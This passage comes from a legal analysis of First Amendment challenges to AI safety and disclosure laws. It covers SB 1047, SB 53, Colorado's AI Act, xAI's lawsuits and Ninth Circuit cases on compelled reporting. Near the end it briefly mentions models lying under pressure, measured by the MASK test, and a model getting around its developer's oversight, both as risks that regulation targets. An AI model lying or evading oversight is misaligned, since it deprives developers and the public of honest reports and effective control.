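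A challenger would next argue that model weights are a kind of code, so posting them online is publication and a ban on release is a prior restraint, which courts should presume unconstitutional. SB 1047 would have prevented some open releases in practice, because a developer probably cannot maintain precautions on a dangerous model once anyone can download and modify it. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) acknowledged this effect in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defended an earlier version of the bill.

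Another argument, which does not depend on weights, compares AI companies to the social-media companies in *Moody*. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a company exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails. Barthold also invokes the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, also draws on *Moody*. This argument, if a court accepted it, would protect both models that people can download and those that a company offers only through its own website.

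### The argument that the ban regulates function

The code cases give developers less help than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. *Bernstein* has no legal force because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The panel had also taken no position on object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, and had remarked that much software is surely not expressive. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit told judges to consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

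*Corley* is the best precedent for California because the people who had posted the code lost. The Second Circuit upheld an order barring them from posting DeCSS because the order targeted what the program did, regardless of what it might convey to a reader. The judges compared it to a ban on trafficking in skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some keys bore slogans. They applied intermediate scrutiny, much like the *O'Brien* test, so the order stood even though Congress could have relied on punishing people who broke into DVDs. The judges also thought acting later would do little good, since anyone in the world could copy the program as soon as it was online. Downloadable weights present the same problem, and the potential harm is far greater than film piracy.

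Weights also look less like speech than source code does, because a training process produces them and even experts can't read them directly. Salib and colleagues pointed out that leading researchers had needed months, and a lot of computing power, to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. *Universal v. Corley* weakens this argument, because the judges called it irrelevant how easily people can understand a work, and found that experienced programmers often read object code. The better argument is that developers don't use weights to communicate. Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which nobody considers speech even though taking it apart may be the best way to learn how it works.

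Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as a state could not ban a video game by calling it object code. He considers the risk small because most people use AI models online without needing the weights. But SB 1047's ban would have applied to online access too, so his reasoning does not fully apply to the bill.

A recent Third Circuit ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), favors California. A company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns challenged a New Jersey law against distributing them to people who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. It upheld the dismissal because the company had not given enough detail to show that its files were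 expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness to be covered, arguing that appeals courts now disagree. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reported in September that the Court had ordered New Jersey to respond, which does not mean the justices will take the case. If they did and sided with the company, California would lose its argument that weights fall outside the First Amendment altogether, although it could still rely on *Corley*.

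SB 1047 also lacked the main defect of the encryption rules because it did not require developers to get a license, a point the California Assembly analysis emphasized. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and faced a lawsuit if they judged it badly. A licensing law would have been harder to defend. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines model licensing as a proposal that faces limits under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law.

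Even so, the attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction against a model's release, and such an order would be a clear prior restraint if the model counted as speech. The bill's vague standard would have added to the First Amendment problem, because a cautious company might have held back a lawful model if it could not tell which risks were "unreasonable."

The *O'Brien* test requires the government to show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it, as the Sixth Circuit stressed in *Junger*. To show this in 2024, California would have had to rely on test results and expert predictions, because no AI model had caused harm on the scale the bill described.

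### When the danger lies in what a model tells people

The claim that SB 1047 regulated function is weakest where a model is dangerous because of its answers. The bill's definition of critical harm included cyberattacks for which a model only provides "precise instructions." A judge would have had to examine the information a model provided to apply the bill's exclusion for information that people could reasonably find elsewhere, so a challenger could argue that the ban depended on content. That argument is much weaker against a ban on a model that breaks into a power grid without human help, because the break-in is not speech.

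Courts have reached different results on whether the First Amendment protects dangerous instructions. In *Universal v. Corley*, the Second Circuit cited rulings that it does not protect instructions for building an explosive device or breaking the tax laws, and one that it does protect instructions for a dangerous sex act. The court also discussed its earlier ruling on Recurrence, a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. That ruling let regulators make the program's sellers register because they had told customers to follow its signals mechanically, with "no second-guessing." By the same logic, the claim to protection would be weaker for a model that gives orders to other machines than for one that explains chemistry to a student.

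Salib and colleagues argue that a model's answers are nobody's expression. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, a subject its makers probably know nothing about. They see a model as a tool for expression, which gets weaker protection than speech itself. A state can ban outdoor fires in a dry year even though this stops protesters from burning effigies, and Salib and colleagues think it can ban a dangerous model on the same basis. They add that a model's help with a mass killing would almost certainly fall within an existing First Amendment exception, such as the one for speech integral to a crime.

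Their argument is persuasive for the gravest cases but less secure for borderline scientific answers, because the public's right to receive information may not depend on whether a human wrote it. Salib and colleagues agree that courts should strike down a law that forbids AI systems to criticize the government. California would therefore have had to defend its ban by pointing to the danger, not just by claiming that the speaker was a machine.

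### What the Supreme Court has said since the veto

Two decisions from 2025 would have helped California. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to content. If Congress can cut off a service on which so many people speak, a state can reasonably argue that it can hold back a model for reasons unrelated to ideas. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and it gave Congress a deference on national security that a state legislature could not expect.

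*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law that requires certain websites with sexual material to check their visitors' ages. Although the law's coverage depended on content, six justices applied intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that Texas may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that the burden on adults was incidental. California could have argued similarly that nobody has a right to detailed help with a mass killing, and that any burden on lawful users was incidental. The comparison is imperfect because courts have long recognized a First Amendment exception for material that is obscene for minors, but never a general one for dangerous technical knowledge.

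*Chiles v. Salazar*, decided by the Supreme Court on March 31, 2026, would have helped a challenger. Colorado had banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state argued that it was regulating medical treatment, which is conduct, and that any burden on speech was incidental. Eight justices disagreed. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that they held the law regulated speech by content and viewpoint when Colorado applied it to a counselor who only talked with her clients. They sent the case back to the Tenth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) lists Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson as the only dissenter.

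After *Chiles*, an AI company could argue that its chatbot also only produces words, and that a state cannot turn those words into conduct by calling them a "capability." This argument is stronger than any available in 2024, when the lower courts had accepted Colorado's claim that its law regulated conduct. But unlike Colorado's law, SB 1047 did not disfavor a particular viewpoint, and it covered systems that can act as well as talk. *Chiles* would have mattered most if the state had tried to block a model solely because of the instructions it could give.

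For the same reason, a developer would have done better to challenge a specific decision than the entire ban. SB 1047 restricted a company's own use of a dangerous model as well as its release to the public, and a company that uses a model to run its laboratory may not be speaking to anyone. After *Moody*, a court hearing a facial challenge would have had to weigh such uses against the cases where the ban stopped expression. The strongest claim would have come from a developer that wanted to post weights for other researchers and had evidence that they study the weights to exchange ideas.

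If a court had applied strict scrutiny, California would have struggled to defend the ban. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but a developer could have proposed less restrictive alternatives, such as screening users, limiting access to the riskiest functions or prosecuting people who misuse the model. California's best response would have been that the ban allowed release as soon as such measures reduced the risk to a reasonable level. That argument might have succeeded for downloadable weights, where few of these measures would last.

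### Safeguards and penalties

The duty to install safeguards was milder than the release ban, since it let a company offer its model as long as it took reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Some safeguards, such as checking who a customer is, don't affect the model's answers. But a developer may also train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes what users can read. Under Barthold's theory, a state that demands such refusals overrides the company's editorial choices. California could have replied that the bill let the company choose its own safeguards and aimed only to prevent catastrophe. A court would probably have applied the *O'Brien* test and upheld the duty, unless the state had used it to demand refusals on a broad range of scientific topics.

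A separate dispute could have arisen over a less noticed clause, which required developers to take reasonable care before release to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. If a company complied by putting a hidden watermark in its model's text, a user who wanted to publish anonymously might have objected. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit said that encryption controls might affect the right to speak anonymously, but it did not rule on the point.

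Penalties add no speech burden beyond that of the duties they enforce, so a fine for failing to build a shutdown capability is as safe from challenge as the duty to build one. A fine for releasing a model would have shared the weaknesses of the release ban, and the bill's fines were large enough to deter lawful releases too. But the fines applied only in cases of harm or imminent danger, which would have helped the state because courts are more willing to punish speech after it causes harm than to stop it in advance. For the same reason, the attorney general's power to seek an injunction was more exposed to challenge than the fines.

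### xAI's challenge to Colorado's duty of care

A lawsuit in Colorado shows that developers will raise speech claims even against a duty to take reasonable care. The state's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, including some that employers use, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked a federal court to block the act before it took effect. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports xAI's central claim, that developing an AI model is an "expressive act."

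xAI concluded from this claim that a duty of care compels speech. It argued that to avoid liability it would have to change Grok's training, system prompts (the standing instructions that guide a chatbot) and outputs to conform to Colorado's views. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's complaint that the act forces developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in AI systems. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI also alleged that the act discriminated by content and viewpoint and burdened users' speech. Its other claims concerned vagueness, equal protection and interstate commerce. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation, which is modest by the standards of SB 1047.

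Two weeks later the U.S. Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed. The department's complaint alleged that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). It did not adopt the speech theory. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since the President's executive order on the subject.

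When the department joined, the act was due to take effect on June 30, and Colorado's legislators were still debating whether to amend or delay it. These accounts from the spring of 2026 predate any ruling on xAI's speech claims. They are good evidence of how a developer would challenge a duty of care, but not of whether a judge would agree.

The same theory would have been weaker against SB 1047. People disagree about what counts as unfair treatment by an algorithm, so xAI can argue that Colorado is imposing its own side of a political debate. A duty to keep a model from helping to cause mass casualties favors no political view. But xAI also claims that the state is forcing it to redesign an expressive product. That claim does not depend on politics, and a developer could have made it against SB 1047's safeguards.

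## What have courts decided about laws that make companies report on risk?

Since 2024 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California and Oregon, has heard free speech challenges to five sets of reporting duties. It blocked requirements to report on content moderation and on risks to children, upheld requirements to report on drug prices, and split over climate disclosures. It has not yet ruled on summaries of AI training data. States have generally won when a company had to report facts about its own business, and lost when it had to give an opinion on a contested subject. The four California cases concerned preliminary injunctions, so a fuller record could still change their outcomes.

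Each dispute has depended mainly on whether judges considered the required speech commercial. If they did, they applied one of the easier tests and the state won; otherwise, they applied strict scrutiny and the state lost. In close cases, judges consider three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

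### Content moderation reports

California's AB 587 (2022) required social-media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to post their terms of service and, twice a year, send the attorney general a report on how they moderate users' posts. Each company had to state whether its terms defined six categories, including hate speech, extremism, misinformation and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. It also had to describe its policies on those categories and count the posts it had flagged, the actions it had taken and the appeals it had received in each one. Omitting or misrepresenting required information could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day.

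X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in 2023. A district judge refused to block the law. He applied the Zauderer test, reasoning that the law only required a company to identify its existing policies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously reversed that decision for the parts of the report that used the state's categories.

The judges found that these parts were not commercial speech. The reports weren't advertisements, and companies had no economic reason to write them. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had extended the definition of commercial speech to sales solicitations, contract negotiations and warnings on retail products, but all of those tell a customer something about the terms of a deal. The reports went beyond that by conveying a company's view on whether it should define and restrict a category of speech.

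California replied that the law was only a transparency measure, and that a company with no policy on hate speech could report that it had none. The judges thought neither point changed the nature of the speech. They reasoned that a platform's terms of service may be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those terms are not. Whether a company counts posts about election fraud as misinformation, for example, is a political judgment. The judges also worried that the state's theory would treat a law requiring platforms to disclose their managers' political affiliations as a mere regulation of commerce, just because some customers might want to know them.

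The court applied strict scrutiny even to AB 587's requirement that companies report statistics. The number of posts a company removes is a fact, but the law made companies sort their numbers into the state's categories, so a company had to decide which posts were racist or extremist before it could report the numbers.

California did not argue that the reports could pass strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit found them broader than necessary because the state could have asked companies whether they moderated a category of content without making them define it, or asked for a sample of removed posts. The court did not say that either alternative would be constitutional. Because California offered no defense under strict scrutiny, the ruling is a stronger precedent on what counts as commercial speech than on how a state might justify requiring reports that are not commercial speech.

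The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody* two months earlier did not save the law from a facial challenge. Every company that filed a report would have to reveal its position on the same contested subjects, so the judges did not need to examine each platform separately. They left open whether California could still require general descriptions of how companies enforce their terms and respond to users' complaints. On appeal, X had not challenged the duty to post terms of service.

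### Reports on risks to children

The same three judges had decided another California case less than three weeks earlier. The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022) mainly regulates how online businesses handle children's data, but it also required a written risk assessment for every service that children were likely to use. A business had to consider eight questions, including whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content" and whether its algorithms could harm them. It then had to write a plan, with a timetable, to reduce each risk before children used the service. The attorney general could demand copies. Intentional violations of the act carried a penalty of $7,500 per child.

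NetChoice, the trade association from *Moody*, challenged the act on its face. California argued that the assessments were incidental to its rules on data, the kind of argument that had succeeded for Congress in *FAIR*. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) because the provision's main effect was to compel speech. The court explained that a state cannot protect a speech rule by putting it in the same statute as separate rules about conduct.

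The assessments would have stayed private even after the attorney general received them, but that did not help the state either. The Supreme Court had already recognized that the First Amendment can apply to information a person must disclose only to the government, so a state cannot avoid a compelled speech claim simply by keeping the reports confidential.

The judges also objected that the act turned private businesses into censors. California argued that a company could assess its data practices without taking a position on what material was harmful, but the state's own example undermined this argument. In that example, a pupil who researches eating disorders for a school project may later see more material on the subject. A company can't estimate the risk without deciding which of that material is harmful, and it would then have to keep children from seeing the harmful material.

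The district judge had assumed that the Central Hudson test applied and found that the act failed even that test. The Ninth Circuit had no doubt that strict scrutiny applied to the risk assessments. The assessments were not advertisements, they covered controversial public issues as well as the company's own services, and businesses had no clear economic motive to write them. A business's opinions about a service are not all commercial speech just because it earns money from that service.

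The judges accepted that requiring companies to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be unobjectionable. They were concerned because the risk in this case was that children would encounter speech the state disfavored.

The panel kept the injunction against the assessments and the provisions that depended on them, but lifted the rest. The district judge had blocked the entire act, partly because she thought the remaining rules could not work as intended without the assessments. The act gave companies that wrote assessments 90 days to fix other violations. The appeals judges found that she had overstated the likelihood that the valid parts would have to be struck down too. In a later opinion in the same case, the Ninth Circuit noted that the assessment duty remained blocked.

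### Drug price reports

By contrast, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon reporting requirement in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), known as *PhRMA v. Stolfi*. A 2018 state law requires drug makers to report to the state when they sharply increase the price of certain drugs, and to explain what contributed to the increase. The industry's trade association persuaded a district judge that the law violated the First Amendment, but the Ninth Circuit treated the reports as commercial speech and reversed his ruling.

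Price is a basic term of any sale, so it was harder for drug makers than for X to argue that their reports were unrelated to a transaction. But explaining a price increase requires a company to say more than the price itself. *Stolfi* is therefore some evidence that a state may require a company to explain a decision, at least if the explanation is closely related to what the company sells.

### The climate disclosure laws

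*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* is the most useful of these cases because the judges allowed one reporting duty and rejected two others in a single decision. California passed two climate laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, wrote SB 253. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

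SB 253 divides emissions into three groups. For a cement company, Scope 1 would cover carbon dioxide from its own kilns, and Scope 2 would cover emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions along the value chain, such as those from a supplier's quarry or a contractor's trucks. Under SB 261, the same company would have to consider how climate change might affect its business, including through new laws, lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

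The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over California's SB 253 and SB 261 in 2024. In August 2025, Otis Wright, a district judge in Los Angeles, refused to suspend either law because he considered the disclosures commercial speech. That November, the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold while it considered the appeal, but let SB 253 proceed. At oral argument in January 2026, the two sides debated whether the laws unconstitutionally compelled speech and whether the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial commercial speech (King & Spalding, *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261*, 2026). The judges ruled on November 9, one day before the first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due.

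#### Direct emissions

The majority treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures as commercial speech. They are facts about emissions from a company's own operations, and they matter to its investors. The majority compared them to "product warnings in capital markets," because high emissions may signal a greater risk of poor returns. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) also quotes the majority as saying that a company does not have to accept blame, attach moral significance to its emissions or endorse California's climate policy.

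This broadens the usual idea of a commercial transaction. A pension fund that buys shares in a cement company might read its emissions report, even if the customers who buy its cement never do. If information for investors can be commercial, the category covers more than advertisements and shop notices.

The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the Zauderer test could apply instead. It found that California had substantial interests in giving investors accurate information and reducing emissions. It credited studies that found emissions had fallen by about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting. It rejected the argument that the state should have limited the duty to public companies or produced its own estimates.

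California lost on a third interest, preventing misleading speech. It argued that some companies advertised themselves as environmentally responsible while misleading customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges found no evidence that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people, and said that lobbying against climate bills while using green branding is not inherently misleading. That loss did not affect the outcome for Scope 1 and Scope 2. But if courts limit the Zauderer test to disclosures that prevent deception, a state in another case would need better evidence of deception than California had.

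#### Value-chain emissions

The majority held that Scope 3 reports were not commercial speech, even though they would also contain numbers. Scope 3 emissions come from many other businesses, so the majority thought the figures were too remote from the reporting company's own operations and from investors' decisions about it.

A cement company would have to collect data from its suppliers and contractors or estimate their emissions from industry averages. The majority also doubted that either method would produce figures accurate enough to justify requiring companies to publish them, when California could rely on voluntary reports or make its own estimates. According to Morrison Foerster, the state also had no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The requirement therefore probably fails strict scrutiny, even if California's interests are compelling.

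The state had better evidence for the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements, but it also faced an easier test. One objection was that the state could possibly estimate emissions itself. The majority rejected that possibility as a reason to strike down the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements, but counted it against Scope 3. Once the judges decided that Scope 3 reports were not commercial speech, the state had to justify its choice of method much more fully.

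#### Climate-risk reports

The majority held that SB 261 also compels noncommercial speech, because companies would have to make "subjective ideological assessments." To write a risk report, a company must predict future legislation, litigation and reputational damage, and decide how climate change should influence its business model and plans. The majority considered these value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, which companies would have to express within a framework set by the state.

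Strict scrutiny was again decisive. The majority found SB 261 likely unconstitutional in its entirety, reasoning that California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure to inform investors or regulated emissions directly to reduce them. The state also had not shown that the law would reduce emissions.

#### The line between facts and judgments

The majority mainly distinguishes a company's record of what it has done from its judgment about what may happen or what it ought to do. Under that distinction, a state may require a company to report last year's emissions, but not to forecast how climate policy will affect it. The majority's treatment of Scope 3 emissions shows that factual information must also concern the company's own operations and have a reasonably close connection to a transaction.

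This distinction is not sharp. Scope 2 emissions come from a power company's plants, but the majority grouped them with the reporting company's operations, presumably because the company controls how much electricity it buys. Reporting past emissions also involves some estimation. And investors routinely care about predictions, since a company's value depends on what it will earn. In their annual reports, public companies already warn shareholders about possible lawsuits and changes in the law. The majority's strongest reason for treating SB 261 differently is the combination of prediction and political controversy. If prediction alone made speech noncommercial, much ordinary financial disclosure would be open to challenge.

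*Sanchez* also qualifies *X Corp.* The emissions reporting requirement survived even though climate change is at least as controversial as content moderation. The subject of a report can apparently be contested as long as the company does not have to take a position on it. A cement company can measure its kilns' emissions without deciding whether California's climate policy is wise, whereas AB 587 required a company to classify users' speech before it could produce a figure.

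#### The partial dissent and what happens next

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion. Judge Mark Bennett, who had also sat on the panels in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, agreed with part of the outcome but did not join the majority's reasoning for it, and he dissented from the rest, as WilmerHale reports. The distinction between facts and judgments therefore had the support of two of the three judges. Other three-judge panels in the Ninth Circuit must still follow it unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overrules it.

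The district court must still decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in effect without it. If it isn't, California probably couldn't enforce the Scope 1 and Scope 2 duties either, even though the majority found them likely constitutional. State law governs severability, and the Ninth Circuit noted in *X Corp.* that courts normally keep the valid part of a California statute that includes a severability clause.

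Either side could ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale thought further review was likely because the judges had disagreed, and estimated that the deadline for a petition was around November 23. The Dispute Index, updated on November 23, still said that either side might request rehearing. The last entry in the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* is the November 9 decision. The district court has not yet decided, on a full record, whether either law is constitutional.

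### Training data summaries

The fifth dispute is the only one about AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before they offer a system to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and how they serve the system's purpose. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers of any size and to systems released since the start of 2022. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

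xAI sued shortly before the law took effect. It argued that the summaries would compel its speech and reveal trade secrets, and that the law was too vague. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without suing. If California accepts those as adequate, xAI will find it harder to show that the law requires it to disclose anything valuable. Its free speech theory is broader. xAI wants courts to confine the Zauderer test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a transaction. Either limit would threaten many existing rules on financial, environmental and safety disclosures.

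#### The March 2026 ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he reasoned that the training data summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, someone who wants medical answers may reasonably want to know, for reasons that aren't political, whether a developer trained its model on medical data.

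xAI argued that the law's real aim was to expose bias and influence what its models say. Bernal was not persuaded. The passage about biased data came from a labor group that supported the bill, not from a legislator, and nothing in the statute requires a company to report on bias or change its model. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically slanted, but he saw that as one legitimate way among many to compare products. In *X Corp.*, by contrast, the contested categories were in the statute itself.

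Bernal applied the Central Hudson test instead of the more lenient Zauderer test because AB 2013 was far removed from misleading advertising. That made California's position less secure, since under Zauderer the state would have less to prove about the usefulness of each topic. Bernal thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from a training data summary, and he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. But evidence might later show that the summaries do little to help people choose, or that the state demands more than it needs, and consumer curiosity is generally not a substantial interest by itself. He therefore cautioned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

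He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage. The statute does not define "high-level summary," but its list of topics gives developers a good idea of what to include. xAI had brought an as-applied challenge, so it could not rely on difficulties that only other developers might face.

#### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, nine days after it decided *Sanchez*. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28. The disclosure duty remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

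xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny. It also argues that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect for their own models. California answers that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The worry resembles the one in *X Corp.*, where the judges feared that a state could demand almost anything from a company by calling it useful to consumers.

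California has support from several outside groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote the flow of accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting the state with 28 scholars and civil society groups.

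*Sanchez* should help California more than it helps xAI. A developer's choice of training data is a fact about its own operations, and the summary describes a product that people can use or buy. Some topics concern other parties, such as the owners of datasets, but the developer acquired the data and should know more about it than a cement company knows about its contractors' trucks. xAI's best response is that its sources are commercially sensitive and that ordinary users learn very little from a general summary. Those arguments would matter under the Central Hudson test, but they do not make the speech political.

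A ruling for California might still leave the *Zauderer* question open. The *Sanchez* majority avoided it by upholding the requirement to report emissions figures under the harder test, and the judges in xAI's case could do the same. States would then know that requirements to disclose facts can survive a challenge, but they still wouldn't know how much evidence they need to defend them.

### Features of the reports that survived and failed

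In June 2026, before *Sanchez*, Sokhansanj and Arnold suggested that courts might be separating disclosures that cast a product as harmful from those that explain how it works. The emissions figures do not fit that pattern well, because they can make a company look bad and the majority compared them to warnings. The pair's advice to legislators, which has held up better, was to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect the facts to a product, and not make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

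| Feature | Reports that survived | Reports that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Direct emissions figures; drug prices and the reasons for increases; descriptions of training data | Definitions of hate speech and misinformation; judgments about harm to children; predictions about climate risk |
| Whose activity it concerns | The company's own operations or products | Often other people's: users' posts, harmful content online, suppliers' emissions |
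| Link to a transaction | Useful to customers or investors | Too remote, or mixed with opinions on public issues |
| State's framing | Company need not take a political position | Company must apply contested categories or make value-laden assessments |
| Duty to act on the report | None | A plan to reduce the risks in *NetChoice*; none in *X Corp.* or *Sanchez* |
| Evidence of benefit | Studies of emissions reporting in *Sanchez*; still open to dispute in xAI's case | None showing that Scope 3 or climate-risk reports reduce emissions |
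| Confidentiality | Not needed for survival | Did not save the assessments in *NetChoice* |
| Test | A test for commercial speech | Strict scrutiny |
| Current status | Drug price duty upheld; emissions and training data duties in force while the lawsuits continue | Likely unconstitutional, according to preliminary rulings |

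## Would the published safety frameworks survive?

Most of what SB 53 makes large developers publish would probably survive a free speech challenge, because most of it describes the company's own practices. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that accompany each new model are the most likely to be struck down. To write one, a company has to judge whether its product could contribute to mass deaths, and in *Sanchez* the Ninth Circuit rejected compelled predictions about climate risk. The closest precedents concern emissions, social media and children's websites, so any conclusion about AI documents is uncertain. The same reasoning applies to New York's amended RAISE Act, which covers nearly the same topics.

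California's legislature had some warning that reporting duties may compel speech. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which it relied, acknowledged this and listed it among the interests lawmakers have to weigh against transparency.

### Facts, forecasts and value judgments

A single paragraph of a safety report can contain a fact, a forecast and a value judgment. If a developer reports that its model answered 1 in 50 dangerous biology questions in a test, it is stating a fact. If it adds that the model is therefore unlikely to help an amateur build a weapon, it is making a forecast. If it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, it is making a value judgment.

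Counsel Stack, a legal research site, publishes the section of SB 53 that lists what each document must contain. A large developer's framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. Six of them require little more than an account of the company's own practice:

- how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
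- when it updates the framework;
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how its internal governance ensures that staff carry all this out.

A company can cover these topics by describing who may copy its weights, which outside laboratory tests its models, or which executive approves a release. If it never hires outside evaluators, it can presumably say so, which would reveal a business decision rather than a political belief.

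Risk thresholds are harder to classify. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, describes the thresholds xAI set before the law took effect. For biological and chemical risks, a model had to answer less than 5% of restricted questions. For loss of control, its dishonesty rate had to stay below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

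xAI's use of those numbers is a fact, but choosing 1 in 20 over 1 in 200 reflects a judgment about how much danger people should tolerate. A company required to describe how it defines its thresholds may have to explain that judgment.

Few developers have been so specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published policies and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable," with no measurable condition. A developer that calls a risk "acceptable" publicly expresses a value judgment, but California did not choose the word, and a numerical threshold would satisfy the statute just as well.

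Disclosures about mitigations are mostly factual. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports, for example, that xAI's Grok 4 had narrow filters against requests related to biological and chemical weapons. The framework must also cover how the company reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. Adequacy is a value judgment, but a company can describe its review procedure without publishing a judgment about any particular model.

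The tenth topic, catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, is the most delicate. A developer must explain how it assesses and manages this risk, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight, even if the developer considers that far-fetched.

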